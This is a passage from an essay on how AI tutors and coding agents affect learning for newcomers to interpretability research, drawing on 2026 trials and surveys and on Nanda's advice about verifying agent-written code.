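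The largest trial covers subjects closer to interpretability, including statistics, optimisation and machine learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Many built coaches that answered with questions, or tutors that supplied practice problems. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Even with 7,200 students, the trial was too small to show which designs worked best. Someone studying alone would also have to do the instructor's work of designing the tool.

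A good tutor isn't enough if learners don't engage with it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year school experiment in which the median student wrote to the AI tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and the gains resembled those from the same practice software without AI. By contrast, *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI tutors that planned lessons, taught and set problems for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors.

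These trials fit Nanda's advice reasonably well, although none tests it directly. The gains were clearest where students had structured lessons, practice or an exam to prepare for, and the results were weakest where students mostly ignored the tutor or used it for quick answers.

### What coding agents change

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit programs themselves, create a problem for Nanda's argument. A project can't show newcomers their gaps if an agent gets them past every point where they would have been stuck.

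*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in an experiment with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent that edited the code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from better programs.

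Students who scored higher on an initial quiz about web programming understood their code better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. They also wrote more accurate programs with the chatbot, but nearly everyone's program was accurate with the agent, so you couldn't tell from the finished programs who lacked the background. An interpretability newcomer with an agent could likewise produce a convincing plot without knowing what a projection is.

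The experiment was short, did not involve interpretability and used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Better agents would make fewer mistakes for users to catch, but would probably also give users even less reason to read the code.

Studies of programmers outside the laboratory suggest something similar. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Yao followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in skill, because one used AI to support practice and the other used it to avoid practice. Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from patterns such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error.

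Experienced people seem to learn before they delegate. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 19 of 20 interviewed practitioners said they developed their own understanding of unfamiliar work before handing it over. Fifteen of them did so by asking AI for explanations, so the same person can use AI both to learn and to produce code.

Nanda's guide had a similar rule in 2025. He encouraged people to use AI heavily for research code, but to write code themselves first when learning a new library. If an agent wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommended rewriting it by hand before publishing. Rewriting becomes less practical as agents write more of the code, and AI systems can now plan and run whole interpretability experiments. A quicker check is to run the agent's program on a case with a known answer, such as removing (1, 2) from (4, 3).

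Statements from 2026 about what newcomers must still know are scarce and general. For its winter 2027 round, MATS gave applicants to its empirical track one or two standardised tests of "research taste and technical implementation skills". Research taste means judgement about which ideas and experiments are worthwhile. ARENA still includes a coding assessment. A search found no mentor or programme that said in 2026 which parts of linear algebra are no longer necessary because of AI agents.

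Developers' accounts give a better idea of what work remains. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 36.9% described taking on work they couldn't do before. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves people to judge it.

Knowing how to carry out a linear algebra calculation was already of little value for determinants and row reduction, and AI agents are now making it less valuable for einsum too. People still need to understand what a calculation means as long as they have to judge the results. An agent can run PCA on a million activations and report that one direction explains 96% of the variance, but the researcher has to know to ask whether the agent subtracted the mean.
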